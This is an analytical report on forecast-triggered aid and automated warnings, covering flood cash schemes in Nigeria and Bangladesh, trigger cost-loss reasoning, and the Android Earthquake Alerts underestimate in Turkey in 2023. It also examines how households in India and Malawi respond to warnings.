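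All 53 communities flooded, but this is weaker evidence for the trigger than it looks. Flood Hub forecasts at most seven days ahead, and the early payments went out 15 to 53 days before the October peak, so a forecast of that peak can't have triggered them. They were probably triggered by forecasts of earlier, smaller rises, and GiveDirectly doesn't report how often those forecasts came true. The result mainly shows that GiveDirectly chose the right wards, which it did in May using flood history and advice from Nigeria's hydrological agency. If it had paid everyone in those wards on 1 September, it would have been right just as often.

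### Adamawa State and the disputed trigger

Accounts of flood payments in Adamawa State, on the Benue River in north-east Nigeria, differ on which forecast triggered them. Context, a news site, reports that the International Rescue Committee's 2022 pilot relied on AI and drew on GloFAS, which the site calls an AI model. Other accounts mention Google's forecasts or both systems.

GloFAS is not an AI model. It couples weather forecasts with a hydrological model, as PreventionWeb explains.

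According to the International Rescue Committee's own documents, its staff set thresholds for river level, flow and rainfall in 2022 with Nigeria's hydrological agency, its meteorological agency and the Upper Benue river basin authority. They monitored GloFAS and FANFAR, a flood-forecasting platform, alongside the gauges. The committee does not describe using Google's forecasts that year. Google.org paid for the pilot, which may explain the confusion about Google's role.

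The thresholds in the International Rescue Committee's slides, *IRC Nigeria Climate Resiliency* (2022), are inconsistent with one another. The table compares them with the readings from July 2022.

| Measurement | Reading | Warning level | Flood level |
|---|---|---|---|
| River at Dasin Hausa, 17 July | 6.33 m | 6.0 m | 6.5 m |
| River at Wurobokki, 25 July, by the basin authority's levels | 5.71 m | 4.0–5.0 m | 5.5 m |
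| The same reading, by the hydrological agency's levels | 5.71 m | 5.0–6.0 m | 6.5 m |
| Flow at Wurobokki in late July, by the hydrological agency's levels | 1,185 m³/s | 2,290 m³/s | 2,780 m³/s |

The river at Wurobokki was in flood according to the basin authority's levels but only at the warning stage according to the hydrological agency's, and the flow was about half of what would justify a warning. The two agencies may measure height from different zero points, but a scheme that relied on only one of them could have made a different decision depending on which it used.

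The three agencies confirmed that the trigger had been reached. The meteorological agency also gave an 80% chance that rain in early August would exceed its threshold. The plan in the slides was to release money at 95% confidence, a much higher level than the cost-loss rule would normally require for cash.

On 27 July the organisation began paying 725 households 195,000 naira each, worth about $400 to $450. Flash floods had already cut off three of the six communities, which could be reached only by boat. The river flooding that followed was severe, partly because of water released from the Lagdo dam in Cameroon. The trigger had correctly signalled a flood season, but the payments reached half of the communities after the first floods.

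The pilot's design also made a correct trigger likely. The six communities flood almost every year. According to the slides, most forecasting models are built for 5-year floods, but the project was too short for a trigger set at that level, which would have had only a one in five chance of firing in a season. A trigger for ordinary seasonal floods would almost certainly fire, though the organisation warned that it was more likely to give false alarms.

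In June 2024 Google.org gave the International Rescue Committee and GiveDirectly $4.6 million to reach 7,500 people in Adamawa and Kogi, and the International Rescue Committee told Context that it would now combine Google's Flood Hub forecasts with other tools. On 2 September 2024, when floods had already affected more than half a million people in Nigeria, the International Rescue Committee was preparing an emergency response for the worst-hit households in Adamawa and Borno states, according to a statement that Future Media News reposted as *Devastating flooding in Nigeria* (2024).

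The Nigerian Red Cross began helping 3,000 households in Adamawa on 9 September, when GloFAS showed that the flood risk had reached the trigger for aid (Anticipation Hub, *The Nigerian Red Cross Society acts to protect people ahead of floods*, 2024). Floods followed, and Aslem's *Adamawa Flood* (2025) counts 1,896 severely affected households in five local government areas.

A separate scheme, which the UN and the Nigerian government approved in July 2025, uses both GloFAS and Flood Hub as data sources, according to Anticipation Hub's *Nigeria's National After-Activation Review* (2025). A GloFAS forecast triggered its first activation that September. World Food Programme's *Anticipatory Action to Mitigate the Impact of Flooding in Nigeria* (2025) gives the forecast as at least 3,132 cubic metres per second at Wuroboki (also spelled Wurobokki) within five days. The hydrological agency's flood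 level there is 2,780, but the two numbers aren't directly comparable because the forecast is a modelled flow and the flood level is a gauge threshold.

In Nigeria, national agencies confirmed the flood forecast before the UN released $7 million, according to Anticipation Hub's *The UN and partners deliver anticipatory actions ahead of floods in Nigeria* (2025). The World Food Programme sent households about $135 each, reaching at least 73,000 people. *Nigeria*, a workshop report by the UN's humanitarian office (OCHA), records that the flood then came as predicted.

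This scheme was also limited to a fixed area. It acted in four local government areas, while floods affected 112 across the region, according to the World Food Programme (2025). The scheme covered only part of one river, so its inaction in the other 108 was not a forecast failure, but people there still went without its help.

### The Jamuna River in Bangladesh

GiveDirectly's next test is on the Jamuna, one of Bangladesh's largest rivers. Rest of World's *AI Forecasts Unlock Aid for Farmers Before Floods Strike* describes the 2026 plan, which covers more than 100,000 families in the north of the country. When Flood Hub forecasts that more than half of a village will flood, staff check the forecast against the national flood centre's river gauges and warn farmers four days ahead. Affected households receive about $85.

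This trigger is much higher than the 20% in Kogi. This may be because up to a quarter of Bangladesh floods every year and farmers depend on ordinary floods, so some water in a village is not a disaster. The cross-check is also stronger because Bangladesh has a dense network of gauges, so a forecaster can compare the model with measurements from the same river.

GiveDirectly's *Call for Expressions of Interest* describes a randomised trial with four groups in four districts. Some families get only a warning, some get cash before the flood, some get cash afterwards, and some get neither a warning nor cash. Comparing the first two groups would show how much the cash helps beyond a warning alone. GiveDirectly does not appear to have reported whether the trigger fired in 2026 or whether a flood followed.

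The 2025 season showed that such a trigger can miss crop losses caused by heavy rain. On Jamira, an island in the river, farmers expected the usual flood between July and September and delayed planting. The flood didn't come, so some planted in early September, and unusually heavy rain then submerged the crops. One farmer, Mohammad Anisur Rahman Sujan, ended up about $4,400 in debt. River-flow forecasts are a poor guide to flooding from rain that falls directly on fields, which was also part of the problem in Mozambique.

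### Acting in vain and holding back

*Ugandan early flood warning system triggers pre-disaster humanitarian action* (2015) reports that the Uganda Red Cross first distributed supplies in response to a GloFAS forecast in November 2015, and that the area flooded. The second activation, in April 2016, was a false alarm. The managers had said they would accept one success in two attempts, but with only two attempts, the true success rate could be anywhere from 1% to 99%.

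The Red Cross Red Crescent Climate Centre's *Smarter spending could tackle disasters in Uganda before they happen* explains why the false alarm did little harm. The trenches that people had dug still channelled rain into gardens, and the soap still improved hygiene. The Uganda Red Cross had mainly chosen actions that would be useful even without a flood, and it avoided asking people to relocate or uproot crops.

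Anticipation Hub's *Zambia's Early Action Protocols in practice* describes a protocol that the Red Cross could activate only once per rainy season, which runs from November to April. Staff expected a worse flood later and wanted to save the activation for it. The basic cost-loss rule doesn't account for losing the chance to act later.

In the earlier example, an aid agency's cash payment wastes $20,000 if no flood comes and avoids a loss of $200,000 if one does, so the agency should pay once the probability of a flood reaches 10%. Suppose there is also a 25% chance of a worse flood later in the season, which the agency would recognise in time, and the same payment would then avoid a loss of $400,000. Keeping the money back is worth 25% of $380,000 (the avoided loss minus the $20,000 payment), or $95,000. Paying now makes sense only if it avoids more than $115,000 in losses on average, which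 requires a flood probability of about 58%.

A fund that expires at the end of the year creates the opposite pressure, to pay out even on a weak forecast, because unspent money is lost. Nigeria's review recommended funds that last several years and carry over if no trigger fires.

In January 2023 ten districts reached the Zambian protocol's trigger, but the Red Cross took early action in two of them, Kitwe and Kafue. Anticipation Hub's *Learning by doing* lists modest measures such as health messages and checks on water points in evacuation centres.

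Several schemes have since changed their triggers or plan to. GiveDirectly moved from river levels to flooded area, the Nigerian review recommended several layers of triggers, and the World Food Programme reports that a framework approved in Niger in 2024 is already under revision. Adding a second trigger has opposite effects depending on whether either trigger can release the money or both must fire. If each trigger catches 70% of floods and fires wrongly in 10% of seasons without a flood, and their errors are independent, paying on either one catches 91% of floods but pays wrongly in 19% of seasons without a flood. Requiring both cuts wrong payments to 1% of those seasons but catches only 49% of floods.

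| Rule | Floods caught | Dry seasons with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Either trigger alone | 70% | 10% |
| Pay only if both fire | 49% | 1% |
| Pay if at least one fires | 91% | 19% |

Requiring both triggers to be met suits an evacuation, while accepting either one suits cash payments. If both triggers are global models, they will often be wrong about the same storm, because both rely on global weather forecasts. A river gauge or a call from a dam operator adds more information than a second global model. A plan for Adamawa from the aid organisation Welthungerhilfe (2025) combines the river level at Numan with news that one of two upstream dams has opened.

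### When the organisation that paid writes the report

Most of these accounts come from the organisations that ran the schemes. They are good evidence of dates, amounts, rules and practical problems, and are especially credible when the organisations admit failure. GiveDirectly had little to gain by disclosing that the Mozambique floods never came, and the detail about the three communities already cut off comes from the organisation that was paying them.

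These field reports are poor evidence of how often triggers are right, because organisations write them about the payments they make, and missed events mostly go unrecorded. Logs of alerts have the same gap. The clearest misses here are known only because a scheme was operating nearby.

Early accounts can also mislead. Devex's *Inside the plan to give people cash aid before climate disasters hit*, published about a week after the storm, described payments to communities "days before they were hit by Cyclone Freddy". Google's *How AI flood forecasting can help communities in need* credits the same pilot with "meaningful insights" into the geographical detail and lead time that aid organisations need. Google supplied the forecasts and its charitable arm funded the payments, so neither Google nor GiveDirectly was impartial.

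Mandefro (2026), in *Harnessing AI for Humanitarian Impact*, reports 83% accuracy for GiveDirectly's flood predictions but doesn't define accuracy or give the number of forecasts. Five correct forecasts out of six would give 83%, and so might a model that rarely warned anybody. Mandefro also states that the study relies on self-reported information and is not a formal impact evaluation. The figure has begun to circulate by itself, which makes these limits easy to miss.

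In Kogi, weekly income rose from 4,500 to 10,000 naira and the share of people facing food shortages fell from 97% to 7%. But recipients also got a second payment of $210 after the flood, and incomes and food supplies on a floodplain change with the season. Nobody measured similar families who received nothing, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the payment triggered by the forecast.

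The 2022 pilot in Adamawa had a stronger design because the households that received cash early were selected at random. International Rescue Committee's *Acting Before Disaster Strikes* (2023) compares the 725 households paid in July with 725 paid the same amount in November. The early group took more precautions, such as harvesting early and storing food, and was less likely to cut meals or sell assets. Food security, spending on other things and well-being did not differ significantly between the groups.

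According to the International Rescue Committee's *Impacts of anticipatory cash to small-holder farmers and livestock owners*, 57% of the early group invested in farm tools or livestock, compared with 44% of the late group. Part of that gap may reflect how long each group had had its money rather than the flood. Long floods had delayed the late group's payment by around two months, so it had held the money for about a month by the final survey in December.

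The trial had no group without cash. The share of households with acceptable food security rose from just over a third to about 94% in both groups, but the first survey was in April and May and the last in December, so the trial can't separate the effect of the money from that of the harvest. Pople, Hill and colleagues (2026) found in *The importance of being early* that households in Bangladesh that received cash five days before a flood peak lost fewer assets and were better off during the flood and three months later.

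These studies measure the value of money that arrives before a flood, not the value of the forecast, which depends on how often the predicted flood comes and whether a fixed payment date would do as well. A related study in Bangladesh and Nepal, *Fast Action for Floods* (Christian, Dunsch and colleagues, 2025), compares cash paid within days of a flood with the same help given months later. The timing of aid is easier to randomise than the flood itself, which no agency can control.

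### What a false alarm costs, and who pays

The cost of a false alarm varies widely with how people respond. The table uses the earlier invented figures for cash and evacuation, and adds a farmer whose rice is worth $375 if harvested now or $500 when ripe. Harvesting now gives up $125 of a $500 crop that a flood would destroy completely, so it makes sense when a flood is more than 25% likely.

| | Cash payment | Evacuation | Early harvest |
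|---|---|---|---|
| Who bears the cost | Mostly the agency | The district and families | The farmer |
| Loss if no flood comes | Delivery costs and the chance to help elsewhere | Transport, wages and the risk of theft | The unripe part of the crop |
| Threshold for acting | 10% | 40%, or 10% if lives are at stake | 25% |

Theft is a concern when people evacuate. A man in Kogi told GiveDirectly that his family had moved the children to higher ground but built rafts so that others could stay and guard their property. People asked to evacuate must also trust the agency's warning enough to accept the hardship of leaving, whereas a family that receives cash because of a false alarm keeps the money.

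If a flood forecast is wrong, cash is the least costly aid to have sent only if recipients haven't taken expensive precautions. The money arrives with a message that a flood is coming, and in Adamawa early cash led more households to harvest early and evacuate. Salihu Ali, a farmer there, told Context that he had brought in his maize early and moved his barn uphill, which proved right when the flood came. On the Jamuna, some farmers told Rest of World that they would spend the money on labourers to harvest before the water arrived.

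Suppose an agency pays when the probability of a flood reaches 10%, as the cost-loss rule recommends, and the rice farmer takes the payment as a sign that the flood is nearly certain. He harvests and earns $375, when waiting would have given him a 90% chance of $500, or $450 on average. The payment has cost him $75 in expected income, nearly as much as the $85 that GiveDirectly planned to pay on the Jamuna. The agency can avoid this and still pay at 10% if it tells farmers that a flood is possible but unlikely, and advises them to harvest only if the probability passes 25%.

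## Case report: phone earthquake alerts in Turkey in 2023

On 6 February 2023, Google's Android Earthquake Alerts badly underestimated two earthquakes in south-east Turkey that killed more than 55,000 people. The service uses phones to detect earthquakes and warn people. An earthquake alert is useful for only a few seconds, so a computer has to send it without waiting for a person. Aid agencies, by contrast, usually have days to check a flood forecast before they pay anyone.

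Turkey has a strong disaster agency, AFAD, with its own seismometers, so it is not a low-capacity state in this field. Its case matters here because it is an unusually well-documented missed event in an automated warning service that works across borders without a human forecaster. The same service covers much poorer countries. In October 2026 Google extended it from 98 to more than 200 countries and regions, including Guatemala, according to *Android's Earthquake Alerts System is getting smarter* (Kerns, 2026).

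Machine learning probably had little to do with the failure. *Performance and User Response of Android's Smartphone-Based Alerts* (Mousavi, Robertson and colleagues, 2026) describes how the service detects earthquakes and doesn't mention a trained model. In *The smartphone system that detected seismic activity and saved lives in Venezuela* (Simon, 2026), Mostafa Mousavi, a Harvard seismologist who also works for Google, says the team relied on the physics of wave propagation and patterns of triggered phones. The OECD's *Google's Android AI System Issues Early Earthquake Alerts in Venezuela* (2026) classes the service as AI, but its text is machine-generated and gives no evidence of a trained model. The case is therefore evidence about automated warnings in general, not about neural networks.

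### From a shaking phone to an alert

A smartphone's accelerometer, the motion sensor that lets the screen rotate, can also detect an earthquake when the phone is plugged in and lying still. An earthquake's primary waves arrive first and do little damage, followed by slower secondary waves that cause most of the shaking.

A phone that registers a sudden jolt sends its readings and rough location to Google's servers. A single jolt could be someone knocking the table, so the servers look for many phones shaking in a sequence that fits waves spreading from one point. They then estimate the earthquake's location and magnitude from the waves' arrival times and strength.

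Secondary waves travel at roughly 3 to 3.5 kilometres a second. If an alert goes out 12 seconds after the fault begins to break, the waves have already travelled about 40 kilometres, and people within that distance get no warning. The waves take about 46 seconds to reach a town 150 kilometres away, so people there get about 34 seconds of warning.

The servers also estimate how strongly the ground will shake in each area, on an intensity scale from I to XII. If the estimated magnitude is at least 4.5, the service sends two types of alert. A "Be Aware" alert goes to areas with expected weak shaking (III or IV). It looks like any other notification and doesn't override a phone's Do Not Disturb setting. A "Take Action" alert goes to areas with expected moderate or stronger shaking (V or above). It fills the screen and sounds a loud alarm even on a silenced phone. By 2026 Google had added a level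 between the two.

Magnitude is the hardest part to estimate because nobody can measure an earthquake's final size until the fault has finished breaking, which takes time. Waiting for more data improves the estimate but leaves less time to warn people. Stogaitis (2025), in *Android Earthquake Alerts*, reports that the median error of the first estimate fell from 0.50 to 0.25 magnitude units in three years. But the median depends mostly on the moderate earthquakes that happen every week, so errors could still be very large on the rare ones that kill thousands.

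### 469 alerts

The first earthquake, of magnitude 7.8, struck at 04:17. Google's system estimated its magnitude at 4.5 to 4.9. Each whole step in magnitude represents about 32 times as much energy, so the system underestimated the energy released by a factor of more than 20,000. An earthquake of magnitude 4.9 shakes only a small area strongly, so the system sent Take Action alerts to almost nobody. The table gives the figures from the BBC's *Google failed to warn 10 million of Turkey earthquake severity*.

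| | Take Action alerts | Be Aware alerts |
|---|---|---|
| First earthquake (magnitude 7.8) | 469 | about 500,000 |
| Second earthquake (magnitude 7.5) | 8,158 | just under 4 million |
| First earthquake, rerun with the revised algorithm | 10 million | 67 million |

About 10 million people within 160 kilometres of the epicentre could have received a Take Action alert, with up to 35 seconds of warning. The service sent roughly one such alert for every 21,000 of these people. It also sent half a million weaker Be Aware alerts, but these did little to make up the shortfall, because most people were asleep and a Be Aware alert makes no sound on a phone set to Do Not Disturb.

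Nobody knows how many lives the missing alerts would have saved. They would have given at most 35 seconds of warning, and far less near the epicentre. Thirty-five seconds may be long enough to leave a ground-floor flat, but probably not one on an upper floor.

The rerun shows that the phones had collected enough information for a much better warning. It is weaker evidence that the new algorithm will work in future earthquakes, because Google's researchers revised the algorithm after studying this earthquake and then tested it on the same one.

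### Twenty-nine months to an admission

In the months after the earthquakes, BBC reporters looked for people who had received the strong alert, at first to show how well the technology worked. They asked in towns and cities across the affected area and found nobody who had received one before the first earthquake. Google told the BBC in 2023 that the system had "performed well", and told Android Authority (2023) that the system had detected both major earthquakes and many aftershocks.

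That September, a Google spokesperson told Andrews (2023) that the system had sent alerts for both earthquakes, and that many factors affect whether people receive or notice an alert, including internet access and the time of night. These statements were accurate, but they drew attention to users' phones, when the main fault was in Google's estimate of the magnitude.

Google's researchers made the failure public in July 2025 in *Global earthquake detection and warning using Android phones* (Stogaitis, Cho and colleagues, 2025), a *Science* article that attributed it to "limitations to the detection algorithms". Readers could easily have overlooked it, because the abstract mentions the magnitude 7.8 earthquake only as the largest the system had detected. Stogaitis's announcement on Google's research site described three successful cases and left out the failure.

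Semafor's *Google harnesses Android to track earthquakes* (2025) noted the underestimate three days after the announcement, and the BBC published the numbers about a week later. Elizabeth Reddy, an assistant professor at the Colorado School of Mines, told the BBC she was concerned that the information had taken more than two years to appear.

### Who could have found the error sooner?

Google could have noticed the error in its magnitude estimate. Its servers held the estimate and the number of alerts, and seismic agencies publish official magnitudes soon after an earthquake. Mousavi and colleagues write that Google checks its detections against outside earthquake catalogues. A gap of about three magnitude units would have stood out in that comparison, but Google has not said publicly when its engineers first saw it.

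AFAD knew the true magnitude but had no access to Google's alert counts. The people affected knew only that their phones had not alerted them, which could have been because of a dead battery, a lost connection or a disabled setting.

The reporters' evidence was stronger than they may have realised. If one in ten people across the area had received a strong alert and remembered it, a reporter who asked 50 people at random would have had only about a 1 in 200 chance of finding none of them. A survey of a few hundred residents could have shown within weeks that the strong alerts had not gone out widely, though not why.

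Evidence also came from Earthquake Network, a rival app that people install voluntarily, which ran in Turkey on the same day. Its analysis, *Smartphones enabled up to 58 s strong-shaking warning*, appeared in February 2024, 17 months before Google's. It suggested that phones could have given useful warning of the first earthquake, which pointed to a problem in Google's processing, but it couldn't show how many alerts Google had sent.

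A national service could begin checking alerts without Google's records by keeping a few Android phones plugged in around the country, recording which alerts each one receives and comparing them with official magnitudes. In Turkey, this would have revealed the error the morning after the February 2023 earthquakes. It would not have caught it earlier, because moderate earthquakes would not have exposed a fault that appears in very large ones.

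### Later earthquakes

In April 2025 a magnitude 6.2 earthquake in the Sea of Marmara tested the service again in Turkey. Mousavi and colleagues report that more than 16 million users received alerts. Their abstract gives 90% true positives and 99% precision, but these figures are for the Be Aware alerts.

About 8 million people were in areas with moderate or stronger shaking, but Take Action alerts covered the locations of only 1% of them. Those alerts came 7 to 18 seconds after the shaking had arrived. The system's magnitude estimate rose from 4.8 to 6.0 in about 12 seconds and then stopped rising. That final estimate was less than 0.2 below the true magnitude, but the Take Action zone still lay mostly over the sea. Mousavi and colleagues acknowledge that the Be Aware alerts would mostly have failed to wake people at night.

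The service also missed aftershocks. It estimated the first aftershock at magnitude 4.1 and sent no alert, while other agencies put it between 4.7 and 5.9. This may have happened because millions of people had just picked up their phones to read the earlier alert, leaving fewer phones lying still to act as sensors.

The Venezuelan earthquakes of June 2026 are stronger evidence of improvement because they were nearly as large as those in Turkey. The first had a magnitude of 7.2, and the second, 39 seconds later, had a magnitude of 7.5. The Next Web's *Google earthquake alerts warned 11.4M before Venezuela's quakes* (2026) reports that nearly 1.4 million of the alerts were at the Take Action level, compared with 469 and 8,158 for the two earthquakes in Turkey. According to Global Voices' *Citizens lead relief efforts after major twin quakes in Venezuela* (2026), Venezuela has no national earthquake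 warning system, and scientists regard its seismic infrastructure as practically nonexistent.

More than 2,000 people died in the earthquakes. Nobody has published how many people should have received a Take Action alert, so the share of them who did is unknown. In Harvard EPS's *When the Earth shook, phones saved lives* (2026), Mousavi says that some of the most robust evidence comes from hundreds of videos in which an alert sounds before the shaking starts. The videos show that many people had a useful warning, but they are little help in estimating missed alerts, because people whose phones stayed silent had no alert to film.

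### False alarms

False alarms have been rare, at least when Google counts them by event. *How Android phones became an earthquake warning system* (Timmer, 2025) reports three in about 1,300 alerted events, a precision of 99.8%. Thunderstorms caused two of them by shaking many phones at once, and an unrelated mass notification caused the third by making phones vibrate.

On 14 February 2025, phones in São Paulo and Rio de Janeiro, Brazil, received two false alerts about earthquakes at sea, 55 kilometres from Ubatuba. Agência Brasil's *National Observatory sees no sign of earthquake announced by Google* (2025) reports that the national seismic network, whose instruments can register tremors below magnitude 2, recorded nothing. The University of São Paulo's seismology centre also denied that there had been an earthquake. Sergio Fontes, who coordinates the network, suggested that Google had not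 calibrated the system properly for Brazil, though he was inferring this from outside the company.

Precision falls where real events are rare, as it does for 100-year floods, so a figure from earthquake-prone countries doesn't apply to those with few earthquakes. In a country with no earthquakes large enough for an alert, every alert is false. The expansion to more than 200 countries and regions is therefore likely to include places where precision is much lower, even if the software is just as good.

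Brazil could contradict the alert because it had its own instruments. A country without its own could consult international networks, which would also detect an earthquake of that size, but someone would have to be on duty to check them and tell the public.

If people respond to an alert by dropping to the floor and taking cover, a false alarm does them little harm. The cost-loss rule would then justify alerts at quite low probabilities, which is an argument for favouring the higher magnitude when the estimate is uncertain. False alarms do more harm if people run or jump. At least 359 people were injured in Istanbul in the April 2025 earthquake, mostly through panic, but the reports don't separate the effect of the alerts from that of the shaking.

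### What users told Google

Google attaches a short survey to its alerts. *Android phone network makes an effective early warning system for earthquakes* (Dumé, 2025) reports 1,555,006 responses between February 2023 and April 2024. Of these users, 85% had felt shaking. Only 36% received the alert before the shaking, while 28% received it during the shaking and 23% afterwards.

To the 15% who did not report shaking, the alert could look like a false alarm, even though a real earthquake had usually happened and an evaluator would count the alert as correct. Stogaitis reports that 79% of people who were alerted and felt nothing still found the alert very helpful, compared with 85% of all respondents.

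Mousavi and colleagues found less reassuring evidence about trust in 67,056 responses collected after the April 2025 earthquake. People who felt no shaking rated the alert about as helpful as others did, but were more likely than expected to say they would trust it less in future. Of those who felt no shaking, 398 said this, while 1,022 said the experience had not affected their trust. Late alerts did more damage to trust, since most of the people who lost it had received the alert after the shaking.

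These answers come from people who received an alert and chose to respond, so they probably leave out many who were annoyed and dismissed it. Like a log of flood alerts, the survey also leaves out missed events. It opened on 5 February 2023, the day before the earthquakes in Turkey, but the millions of people whom the service failed to alert could not take it.

### A supplement to what?

Google replies to critics that its service supplements official warnings, which national services have a duty to issue, and does not replace them. This is a fair point. Turkey had no public system comparable to the one on the US west coast, so the failure didn't deprive anyone of a warning they would otherwise have had. Stogaitis estimates that the number of people with access to earthquake warnings rose from 250 million in 2019 to 2.5 billion, mostly because of Android.

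The same figures weaken the reply, because for most of those people Google's service is the only one. Venezuela had no national system to supplement. Harold Tobin, who directs the Pacific Northwest Seismic Network in the United States, asked the BBC whether some places would decide that "Google's doing it, so we don't have to". Neither Tobin nor the BBC named a government that had made that decision, and the high price of seismometer networks may equally explain why some countries lack them.

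A government that relies on the service needs to know how often it fails in that country. The BBC asked Google how the alerts had performed in the 2025 earthquake in Myanmar and had received no answer when it published its report.

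## How people respond to warnings: a randomised trial and household surveys

Google's flood alerts go to smartphones, which many people on floodplains don't have. J-PAL's *Disseminating Flood Warnings to Increase Disaster Preparedness in India* cites a 2019 survey of 81 flood-hit villages in Bihar, in eastern India, where only about one person in five used a smartphone. Families there usually learn about a coming flood from somebody else, if they learn about it at all.

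In *Experimental Evaluation of a Flood Forecasting Tool*, Jagnani and Pande (2019) registered a randomised trial of training villagers to pass on flood alerts. The trial provides little evidence on what happens after a false alarm. Most of that evidence comes from surveys about cyclone and tsunami warnings, which reached people through government officials, radio and loudspeakers.

### Volunteers in 160 village councils

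The trial covers 319 panchayats, local councils that each govern two to five villages. In all of them, Android users who have switched on location services get an alert when Google's system forecasts a flood. A computer randomly chose 160 of the councils to have volunteers as well. Yuganter, a Bihar charity, trains the volunteers, who are paid to spread each alert by loudspeaker, phone call, text message and door-to-door visits. The 319 councils have more than 3.6 million residents, according to Jagnani and Pande in *Including vulnerable communities in extreme weather early warning systems*.

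The fullest results come from *The impact of a flood forecasting tool on socioeconomic outcomes in Bihar* (2025) by IDinsight, a research firm that surveyed 5,582 households for the economists after the 2023 floods. The table compares households in councils with volunteers with those in councils without.

| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Extra alerts per household | 2.40 (294% more) | 3.52 (503% more) |
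| More likely to receive any alert | 26% | 71% |
| More likely to receive an alert before the water came | 45% | 83% |
| More likely to trust the alerts completely | 56% | 91% |

The increases imply that Google's phone alerts alone reached households without volunteers an average of about 0.8 times in the 2022 monsoon season and 0.7 times in the 2023 season.

The number of extra alerts is harder to interpret, because a family that received one forecast by loudspeaker, text message and visitor may have counted three alerts. The share of households that heard anything before the water arrived is more useful, and the volunteers made a large difference to that share in both years.

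The percentages in the lower rows are relative, and IDinsight doesn't give the underlying shares. A 91% increase in complete trust in the alerts could mean 19% of households with volunteers compared with 10% of those without, or 76% compared with 40%. The share without volunteers can't have been much above 52%, because a 91% increase would then take it past 100%.

J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials, reports nearly the same 2022 figures from an interim survey of 634 households in 119 of the councils, but describes one figure differently. J-PAL reports that households with volunteers were 57% more likely to say the alerts were highly accurate, while IDinsight reports that they were 56% more likely to trust the alerts completely. These may be two descriptions of one survey question. The difference matters because a person can think an alert is accurate but still be unwilling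 to leave home in response.

### Action, health and money

More alerts are useful only if people act on them. J-PAL's *Flood Early Warning Systems for Rural Populations in South Asia* reports that inland households with volunteers were 42.8% more likely to take protective action before a flood than those without. J-PAL gives no matching figure for riverside households. The warning may have added less there because people could see the water rising. Jogender Yadav, a Bihar villager who lost his whole crop in 2022, told Jagnani and Pande that "the river herself tells us when she is coming."

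An earlier Google survey, which PreventionWeb republished, found that 65% of people who received a warning before the flooding took some protective action. The survey had no comparison group, so that figure includes people who would have moved their belongings anyway. The trial's comparison is much better evidence, though J-PAL reports it only for inland households.

Households with volunteers spent about 6,890 rupees less on treating illness and 1,730 rupees less on treating injuries. IDinsight reports these as falls of 35.5% and 8.9%. Both percentages imply the same starting amount, about 19,400 rupees. Families are unlikely to have spent exactly as much on injuries as on illness, so both percentages are probably shares of total medical spending. If so, the total fell by about 44%.

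According to IDinsight, the researchers estimate that each dollar spent on the programme would save households $12.14 to $36.43 in medical costs during a severe flood season. The return would be much lower in a season with little flooding, so the average over many years must be below that range.

A few very large bills can also distort average medical spending. If one household in a hundred pays 300,000 rupees for a hospital stay, that adds 3,000 rupees to the group's average. IDinsight doesn't publish margins of error, so it's unclear how much of the difference could be due to chance.

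Among the worst-flooded households, those with volunteers scored 0.16 standard deviations higher on an index of economic well-being. An effect of that size would move a household from the 50th to about the 56th percentile. These households were also less likely to take out loans, mortgage assets, draw on savings or cut back on essentials.

All of these outcomes are self-reported, weeks or months after the floods. Families that a volunteer visited several times are more likely to remember the alerts, and may feel they ought to praise them. Politeness is less likely to distort answers about medical spending than answers about trust, but spending is easy to misremember. The surveyors also reached only about 79% of the sample. The comparison would be biased if families who fared badly moved away, and more did so in one group than in the other.

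IDinsight describes the results as early. In January 2026, Jagnani's website listed press coverage of the trial but no paper, and none appears to have been published since. The trial is registered to end in July 2026.

### The same forecast in both groups

Jagnani and Pande randomly assigned volunteers to some councils. Google's model issued alerts for both groups of councils, so a difference between them measures the effect of having volunteers pass the alerts on. The comparison doesn't measure the model's accuracy, because any failure to predict floods would have affected both groups.

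The volunteers might have done as well with another source, such as a river gauge upstream. Testing the forecast would require comparing councils whose volunteers relay Google's alerts with councils whose volunteers relay the state's own bulletins. Training and outreach may also have helped on their own, by teaching families what to do whether or not an alert arrived.

Jagnani and Pande say that daily satellite images confirmed Google's alerts were accurate, but they give no precision or recall. Google reports in *Tracking our progress on flood forecasting* that its highest-risk warnings had a precision of about 80% during one early Indian monsoon season. It adds that low precision would mean it had worried many people for nothing and might lose their trust.

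The Indian Red Cross Society's *Improving Flood early warning alert system* describes a parallel project with a less believable result. It says about 1,100 volunteers relayed more than 90 Google alerts in Bihar and more than 40 in Assam, and that volunteers and residents verified all of them as accurate. If Google's precision had been 80%, the chance of 130 correct alerts in a row would be about one in four trillion. More likely, the volunteers accepted any high water as confirmation, or nobody recorded the false alerts.

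If most alerts in Bihar were correct, villagers' trust rose in response to accurate warnings from a neighbour. That doesn't show how they would react if half of the alerts were wrong.

### Warned about a cyclone and still at home

Most people in southern Africa receive warnings of tropical cyclones. The University of Bristol reported in November 2026 that, in household surveys, 90% of people in Madagascar, 80% in Malawi and 77% in Mozambique had received one. Fewer than half evacuated after an alert. The researchers, led by the climate scientist Lizzie Kendon, found that some warnings came too late, some people doubted them, and others could not move or lacked the means.

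A family in a strong house on high ground may be right not to evacuate, but a local study in Malawi suggests that many of those who stayed needed to leave. Chunga (2026), in *When the Warning Arrives but the Action Doesn't*, surveyed 378 households in Makhuwira, a flood-prone area of Chikwawa district that Cyclone Freddy hit in March 2023. Of these, 78.6% had received a warning, 40% took any early action and 30.7% evacuated beforehand. Even if every household that acted had been warned, only about half of the warned households took early action.

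Most other precautions were even less common. About 8.5% of households reinforced their house, 3.7% put up flood barriers, 3.4% stocked up on essentials and 2.4% secured their tools. One couple who built a barrier from stones and sandbags told interviewers that the flood damaged only one of their two houses.

The obstacles Chunga lists include late warnings, people's low sense of their own risk, and a lack of money, materials and shelter. Makhuwira covers 63 square kilometres and has one designated evacuation centre. A more precise forecast would have helped with the late warnings, and perhaps with people's low sense of risk, but they would still have faced a long walk to the centre.

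A larger study, the Malawi Red Cross Society and Danish Red Cross' *Comparative Study in the Early Warnings and Early Actions* (2024), compared places in southern Malawi where the Red Cross had trained and equipped local early warning teams with similar places where it had not. It surveyed 1,663 people in five districts, according to ReliefWeb. In the places with Red Cross-trained teams, 92% of people had heard a warning before Cyclone Freddy, compared with 73% in the others. People in the places with trained teams were also more likely to have heard it four to six days ahead, and almost 20 percentage points more likely to believe it and to act on it.

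Men and women heard the warnings equally often where there were trained teams. Elsewhere, 78% of men and 70% of women heard them. Women over 70 and people with disabilities heard fewer warnings and took fewer precautions.

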